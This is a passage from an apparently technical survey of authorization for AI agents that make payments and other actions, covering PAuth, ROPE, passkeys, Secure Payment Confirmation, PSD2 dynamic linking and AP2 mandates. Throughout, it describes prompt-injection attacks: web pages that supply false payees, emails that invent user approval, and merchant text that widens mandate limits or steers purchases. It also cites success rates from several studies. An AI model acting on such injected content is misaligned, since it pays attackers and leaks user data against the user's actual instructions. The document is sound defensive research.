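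Which model builds the envelope also matters. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that authorization becomes circular when the model that needs it also writes the policy, because a manipulated prompt could then give the agent more authority. PAuth largely avoids this by having each service do its own translation from the signed task.

If the user makes a second request after the agent has read several pages, the envelope for that request has to come from the user's words alone. This is harder to ensure in long conversations, which agent software often condenses to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines a failure in which the software then labels carried-over text as the user's, and the component that authorizes actions relies on the label. A false payee from a web page could enter the envelope this way, and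 the bank would pay it. Signing each request when the user types it should prevent this, as long as the service accepts only the signed text.

### Can any rule be tight enough?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every manipulation without also blocking some legitimate actions. It starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether an agent should act then depends on facts such as who is asking and on what authority, and an attacker can lie about these without writing anything that resembles an instruction. In one example, an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent should probably act only if this is true, but the email looks the same either way.

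In the bill example, the agent might receive an email with a new account number and a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The supplier could have sent this email, or an attacker could have sent an identical one. Let p be the probability that the agent pays the new account after reading it. The agent can't distinguish the two cases, so p is the same in both. If an attacker sent the email, the agent wrongly pays with probability p. If the supplier sent it, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be ½ or more. A better model can't avoid this if it has the same information.

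*APEX* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for defences that plan the agent's steps from the user's request. When a task legitimately requires a step outside the plan, the defence can block the step, and the task fails, or it can decide whether to allow the step using context that the attacker may have influenced.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also showed that false context can mislead current agents. They gave an email assistant tasks that did not authorize it to send anything, and had another model repeatedly revise an email to make sending a reply seem appropriate. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for emails that the model had not revised. The most common trick was to include an invented earlier message from the user.

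This experiment tests agents that decide for themselves what is appropriate. A gate would have blocked every one of those emails, however convincing the context, because a task that doesn't authorize sending has an empty envelope. The trade-off is that the gate also refuses the genuine change of account until the user restates the task.

#### Replies to the objection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that their theorem applies only if the agent observes the same thing in both worlds, and that more verification can remove the ambiguity. If the bank could look up the supplier's account number in a record that the attacker can't edit, the two emails would no longer lead to the same observation. They doubt that verification can cover everything, since an attacker can keep inventing new contexts. For payments, however, a service may need to verify only a few parameters.

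Whether the problem arises also depends on what "appropriate" means. If a payment is appropriate only when it matches the payee and amount the user stated, no email can make a different payee appropriate, and the problem doesn't arise for a fully specified task. If "appropriate" means whatever the user would want after learning all the facts, the problem remains. The gate enforces the first meaning. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) implies that only this meaning allows a definite check. A service can establish that a payment was within a limit, but nobody can observe what the user wanted, so any judgment about that is an estimate. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to calling intent "verified".

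One error may also do more harm than the other. Refusing the supplier's new account makes the user type another sentence, while paying the attacker may lose them £84.20 for good. This favours refusing payments to new accounts, and Bhatia and Neuman similarly argue that an action should require more confidence the harder it is to reverse.

They also warn that a correct refusal can cost the user money. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands far more personal data than the user agreed to share. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to share the data. A refused electricity payment is easier to fix, as long as the user finds out before the bill is overdue.

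#### Allowing values from named sources

One practical answer is to let the user's request authorize particular sources as well as particular values. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) does this for each sensitive parameter. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the request and some trusted account information to determine where each parameter's value may come from. The allowed sources can include the request, a sender named by the user and authenticated by the email system, and protected records such as the user's past transactions. Ordinary software then checks that each of these values in a proposed action appears in one of its allowed sources.

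If the user asks the agent to pay the bill that the supplier emailed, ROPE could accept an account number, even a new one, from the supplier's authenticated email. It would reject the same number if it came from an attacker who merely uses the supplier's name. This resolves the change-of-account case without asking the user, unless the attacker has taken over the supplier's email account.

In tests with the older GPT-4o-mini model, the agent completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. It completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent, two defences that derive their limits from the request. The trade-off Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on the design of the defence.

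### "Do what the guide says"

The choice of design matters most when the user leaves something open. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user specifies. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and its parameters. In a param-open task, the user gives the action, but the agent has to find the parameters in a document or on a page. In an action-open task, the user tells the agent to do whatever the content calls for. Attacks succeeded far more often on action-open tasks than on the other two kinds.

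This is a serious problem for intent binding, because people delegate partly to avoid spelling everything out. The table shows how three versions of the bill task would fare, as inferred from the published rules:

| The user's request | Hossen's gate | PAuth | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay £84.20 to this supplier" | Accepts only that payment | Accepts only that payment | Accepts only values from the request |
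| "Pay the bill my supplier emailed me" | Refuses until the user restates the task | Asks the user about the payment | Can accept values from the supplier's authenticated email |
| "Do what the guide says" | Refuses until the user restates the task | Asks the user about each action | Refuses, unless the guide comes from an authenticated source the user named |

Hossen's policy is the simplest and the strictest. How much it would inconvenience users in practice is unknown, because every guide in the experiment that listed a webhook address listed the attacker's. The tests therefore included no case where a user had to restate a task because of a legitimate guide.

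With PAuth, the agent can save the user a later prompt by first looking up values missing from the task. To pay an emailed bill, for example, it reads the bill, adds the payee and amount to the task, highlights them, and asks the user to sign the new version. If the bill is fake, the highlighted text will include the attacker's account number, and the user's signature will make it part of the authorized task. The protection then depends on the user checking the number, so it has the same weaknesses as a confirmation prompt.

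Agents could ask about missing details, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they rarely did when users left their constraints vague. It recommends that users state before delegating which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, though it did not test whether this helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide some evidence that it can. They gave agents email threads that combined an authorized internal request with an unauthorized message to someone outside the organization. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external communication required their approval, both rates fell to zero, and the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%.

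The survey of authorization architectures suggests two ways to spare users from writing such limits themselves. The system could propose a readable set of permissions for the user to approve or narrow, which takes effort from the user each time. It could also offer templates for common tasks, which are less flexible but easier to check. In a template for bill payment, which suits this approach well, the user could choose the supplier once from the bank's list of saved payees and set a monthly limit. Those choices would define the limits for "pay my electricity bill" without an account number from a web page. A request such as "do what the guide says" has no obvious template, because the user is asking the guide's author to choose the action.

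## Carrying the user's authorization to the service in signed form

A bank can check a payment against the user's task only if it knows what the task was. It can't rely on the agent to report the task, because injected text that changes the payee could just as easily change the agent's report. The user's authorization therefore has to reach the bank in a form that neither a web page nor the agent can forge. One way, which PAuth uses, is for the user to sign the authorization, so that the agent can deliver it but not change it.

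A valid signature shows that someone with a certain private key signed certain data. What the bank can conclude depends on which data the signature covers, whether the user saw them, and who holds the key.

### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a private key that a user's phone, computer or security key uses to sign in to a site in place of a password. Sites request these signatures through WebAuthn, a W3C standard whose second version became final in April 2021. When the user signs in to the bank, the signature covers data from two sources:

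- **The browser** supplies the type of operation, a random challenge that the bank has just issued, and the origin of the page that made the request.
- **The device** supplies a hash of the bank's domain, a counter and several flags. The user-presence flag means that someone touched the device or made a similar gesture. The user-verification flag means that the device also checked who it was, with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

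In the standard's notation, the device signs authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON), its own data followed by a hash of the browser's. The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature, and the origin prevents a phishing site from passing a signature on to the bank.

The flags are better evidence of a person than user activation is, because a simulated mouse click can't supply a fingerprint. But they depend on the software that stores the passkey. Once the user has unlocked them, some password managers ask only for a click, and an agent that controls the whole computer might be able to make that click.

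None of the signed fields contains a payee or an amount. If the user signs in with a passkey and then hands over to the agent, the bank has excellent evidence of who signed in, but the requests that follow are as ambiguous as before.

The bank could ask for a second signature at the moment of payment and include a hash of the payee and amount in the challenge. The signature would then be valid only for that payment. But the user would see an ordinary passkey prompt with no payment details. *Secure Payment Confirmation* (Verbücheln, 2025) lists this missing information among WebAuthn's limits for payments, along with the risk that an attacker could misuse a payment confirmation as a sign-in, or the reverse.

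### Secure Payment Confirmation

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is a browser feature that adds the missing payment details to the signed data. The bank's page gives the browser the payee's name or web origin, the amount, and the card or account to be charged. The browser shows these details in its own window, and the user approves the payment with a passkey. The signature covers the displayed details as well as the challenge, and the signed data has a different operation type from a sign-in.

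For the injected payment, the window would show £84.20 and the attacker's name. If the user approved the genuine payment, the agent could not use that signature to pay someone else, because the bank would compare the signed values with the payment it was about to make. The user still has to read the window, but the signature gives the bank evidence of what the user approved, which a confirmation that stays in the browser does not.

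SPC's main weakness for bank transfers is that it identifies the payee by name or web origin, not by account number. A transfer that pairs the supplier's name with someone else's account number would therefore look right to the user, as it might on the Verifiable Action Card. The bank could include the account number in the challenge, but the user would not see it there.

SPC became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of standardization, in June 2023. It was still at that stage in July 2026, according to W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026). Chrome has supported it since 2021, but as of 2025 Firefox and Safari did not support it.

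### Dynamic linking

European law already requires something similar for many payments. Since September 2019, the technical standards for the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) have required banks to tell customers the amount and payee of an online payment and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. Britain kept a version of this requirement, known as dynamic linking, after leaving the EU, and in November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on legislation to replace the directive. When W3C (2023) announced SPC's candidate status, it presented the feature as a way to authenticate customers and produce the evidence of consent that such rules require.

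Many banks comply by sending a message to their own phone app. In the injected payment, the user's phone would show a request to approve paying £84.20 to a stranger, and an agent confined to the browser could not respond to it. This is probably the best protection bank customers have today, and it doesn't require cooperation from the company that makes the agent.

Banks may skip the check for payments they consider low-risk and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. The customer has to authenticate to add a payee to that list, which limits the risk of the second exemption. British banks also check whether the payee's name matches the account number, which should catch an attacker using the supplier's name. But if the mismatch warning appears only on the bank's page, the agent may be the only one to read it.

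Dynamic linking also depends on someone being there to approve each payment. A user who wants the agent to pay next month's bill, whatever it comes to, can't approve an amount that nobody knows yet.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies whether or not the user is present. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorized an agent to do. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026. That month, Google and Mastercard contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys.

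AP2 is for purchases from merchants, so the electricity supplier has to take part as a merchant. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an initial version for payment methods such as cards, with bank transfers to follow. The examples below therefore assume the user pays the supplier by card.

#### When the user is present

1. The agent puts together an order with the merchant, which signs a description of it called the checkout.
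2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant. The Payment Mandate names the payee, the amount and the card, and is for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so neither works with a different order.
3. A "trusted surface", which is software that doesn't use a language model, shows the contents to the user. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
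4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the mandate, may share it with the card network, and returns a payment token.
5. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, checks the mandate against its order, and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

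AP2's *Agent Authorization* also allows a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the company that makes the agent signs in step 3 with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then shows that the company claims to have the user's consent, and the merchant has to trust that the company's software obtained it.

#### When the user is absent

If the user won't be there to approve the final order, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits on the order and include the agent's public key so that nobody else can use them. When the agent later finds an order within those limits, it drafts "closed" mandates for that order, signs them with its key, and presents the open and closed mandates together.

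The payment limits include a list of allowed payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and the dates on which it may pay. Other limits specify the acceptable merchants and items.

The checks fall to different parties, as set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The signatures, whether the hash matches its own order, and any limits on merchants and items |
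| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment Mandate | The signatures, and any limits on payee, amount, budget and dates |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment token | Whether the token is for this checkout |

In the injected payment, the attacker is the merchant, and a dishonest merchant can ignore a limit it's supposed to check. The payee limit therefore has to be in the Payment Mandate, where the credential provider enforces it.

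The checks also apply only when the agent pays through AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues and checkouts for agents, uses AP2 if both sides support it. In that case, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the merchant to refuse an order that lacks a mandate. But an agent that fills in an ordinary web form bypasses these checks, so a mandate can't protect a user whose agent can also type in their card number.

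### The bill with an exact mandate and a broad one

Let P be the set of allowed payees and [l, h] the allowed range of amounts. The credential provider accepts a payment of amount a to payee p only if

p ∈ P and l ≤ a ≤ h

If the mandate has no payee list, the first condition disappears and any payee is acceptable.

For "Pay £84.20 to this supplier", P contains only the supplier, and both limits are 8,420, since AP2 amounts are in pence. The genuine payment passes, but a payment to the attacker fails even if the agent signs it, because the user's open mandate doesn't list the attacker as a payee.

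"Pay my bills, up to £200" is harder to translate. The user hasn't named a payee, so the agent might draft a mandate with only an upper limit. It's also unclear whether £200 is the limit for each bill or for all of them. If the mandate allows n payments of up to h each and sets a total budget of B, a hijacked agent can send an attacker at most min(n × h, B):

| What the open mandate allows | £84.20 to the supplier | £84.20 to the attacker | Most the attacker could receive |
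|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of £84.20 to the supplier | Accepted | Refused | £0 |
| One payment of up to £200 to anyone | Accepted | Accepted | £200 |
| Twelve monthly payments of up to £200 to anyone | Accepted | Accepted | £2,400 |
| The same, with a total budget of £200 | Accepted | Accepted | £200 |
| Twelve monthly payments of up to £200 to listed suppliers | Accepted | Refused | £0 |

In the middle three rows, every signature on the attacker's payment is valid and every check passes. Better cryptography would not help, because the user did authorize a payment of up to £200 to anyone. A signature can show that the agent stayed within its limits, but not that it chose what the user would have chosen.

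The last row seems to suit household bills best, since people rarely change suppliers. As with an envelope, the limits should also specify the user's own account with each supplier.

These figures assume that the verifiers count correctly, and AP2's unclear units make that harder. Its documentation defines the amount range in whole numbers of pence or cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. The budget's definition doesn't state a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a developer writes 20000 for £200 and the verifier reads it as pounds, the limit becomes £20,000.

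AP2 also has a gap in how it prevents reuse. The protocol forbids the agent from signing overlapping mandates. Credential providers and networks may reject such mandates but are not required to, so the firm obligation falls on the agent, which is the component an attacker is most likely to control.

### Attacks on the mandates

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore relies on the limits in the mandate to cap the damage if an agent chooses badly. This seems right for an exact mandate, but the protection from a broad one depends on who sets the limits and how tightly.

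#### Widening the limits before the user signs

The agent drafts the mandate, so an attacker can try to influence the draft. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high-risk. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant writes in its catalogue that such a purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and its price-quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies these terms into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no payee limit. The trusted surface shows the user both terms but presents them as room for checkout costs, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

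The attack also needs a mistake by the agent's operator. A separate component was supposed to warn the user about any departure from the request, but a software update had loosened its rule. Aviv and colleagues recommend enforcing that rule in ordinary code. The trusted surface should also show the exact maximum, state when there is no payee limit, and reject a maximum above the one the user gave. For the bill, the user would see a clear notice that the agent may pay anyone, and might well question it.

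They also point out that a mandate can name a marketplace while another company supplies the goods. If the user pays the electricity bill through a bill-payment service, a payee list might name only the service, without identifying whose account it credits.

#### Choosing badly within the limits

In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi and colleagues used prompt injection to manipulate product rankings and extract user data from a shopping agent built on AP2's first version. Their evaluation included only ten trials of one shopping task.

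Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on the published code for version 0.2. They used the sample agent for a present user, with small Gemini models from the line that it uses by default. The attacker controlled only the text of product listings:

| Effect of the text | Runs | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved another user's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
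| The final order differed from the listing | 50 | 56% |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | 90 | 73.3% |

These rates are high partly because Louck and colleagues refined the wording between rounds. In the first round, the first attack succeeded in 32% of runs. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5 picked the more expensive product in 1.2% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 41.1%.

The mandates don't cover the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any order exists. Louck and colleagues propose removing the agent's control over the user's identity, so that the agent can request only the signed-in user's payment methods.

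The third attack is closest to the problem with a broad mandate. The injected text makes a factual claim rather than giving instructions, for example that the cheaper product is no longer available, and the agent draws its own conclusion. The order then correctly lists a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues tested checks that compare the order with the listing, and they rejected none of the 68 orders the attack had influenced.

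They also tested how well payee and amount limits work when someone fills them in. The sample agent for a present user leaves them empty, but the one for an absent user sets both. Applied to attacks that had succeeded across 27 models, the limits gave these results:

- The payee list rejected all 634 orders that redirected the payment.
- A maximum equal to the expected price rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price.
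- The same maximum accepted all 597 orders with an unrequested extra, because the total had not changed.
- A tight maximum rejected all 567 orders for a more expensive product, but a generous one would have let them through to a further check.

This supports the designers' claim that limits can contain an agent that has followed injected text. In the electricity bill example, only the payee list would help, because the attacker asks for the expected amount.

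For choices that stay within the limits, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 influenced orders. Among legitimate purchases of a more expensive product, it also interrupted all 16 where the user had given no budget, but none of the eight where the user had given one. The rule would not help with the bill, since the attacker's price is no higher.

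#### Google's response

Louck and colleagues reported the payment-methods attack to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the current sample code when they wrote the paper in September 2026. Their separate report of the attacks based on factual claims was still under review. Those attacks leave every mandate valid, so Google's decision on whether they are flaws will show whether it thinks AP2 should prevent such attacks.

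### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks have their own schemes, which differ in what the user approves and who checks it.

Visa has separate mechanisms for identifying the agent and recording the user's wishes. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, the agent signs its requests to a merchant, much as in Web Bot Auth. The signature covers the merchant's address and whether the agent is browsing or paying, but not what the user asked for. Visa records that in a wider programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in which the user confirms a purchase instruction with a passkey and Visa compares the agent's payment with that instruction. For the bill, the result would depend on whether the instruction names the supplier or only sets a spending limit.

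Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents payment tokens in place of card numbers. Its Verifiable Intent adds a signed record of what the user authorized. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as complementary to AP2. AP2 standardizes how users give and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify that consent as evidence. Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as an audit tool that helps settle disputes but can't prevent a bad payment. In principle, the record could also prevent a bad payment if the bank received and checked it before approving the payment.

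According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), banks and the other parties to a card payment don't yet routinely exchange details of what the consumer authorized. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to give them this information and has released a draft for comment. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make their agent protocols compatible.

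Even a complete record might affect who pays for mistakes more than how often they happen. If an attacker receives £84.20 under a mandate that allowed payments to anyone, the bank could produce the user's signature as proof that it followed instructions. A broad mandate may therefore leave the user worse off than having no mandate, depending on liability rules that AP2 leaves to the payment networks.

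### Actions other than payments

Most actions an agent might take on a website aren't payments. In Hossen's experiments, for example, agents gave an outside application access to the user's account. Services usually handle such permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to their account with another. The application traditionally requests access using a short label called a scope, such as "read billing", which often doesn't identify the account.

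Rich Authorization Requests, an internet standard since 2023, replaces or supplements the label with structured details. The standard's example is a payment with an amount, a payee's name and an account number, but services can define other types. A request for billing data could specify the account, what the application may do with it, and which records it may read. The service shows these details to the user, then issues an access token limited to them.

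This would give the service a precise tuple to compare with the user's task. It would not prevent the unauthorized approvals in Hossen's tests, because an agent in the user's signed-in browser can press "Approve" however detailed the request is. The service could ask for a passkey at that point, but the signature would not cover the details, and SPC displays only payments. Browsers have no equivalent window for granting an application access to an account. A service can build one in its own phone app, as banks have done for dynamic linking, but few smaller services are likely to do so.

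South and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make delegation explicit by having an agent carry three linked credentials: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one signed by the user that states what the agent may do. The proposal is a research design and not a standard. The signed credential resembles an open mandate without the payment. It has the same weakness if its terms are broad, and each service would have to interpret them.

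A 2025 draft by individual contributors to the Internet Engineering Task Force, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, covers less. The user approves a particular agent, and the resulting token names both. The service can then tell that the agent acted for this user, which would help it apply special limits or investigate an incident. But the token doesn't record why the agent acted. If the user has authorized the agent to manage webhooks, a request to register the attacker's address would carry the same two names as a request to register the user's own.
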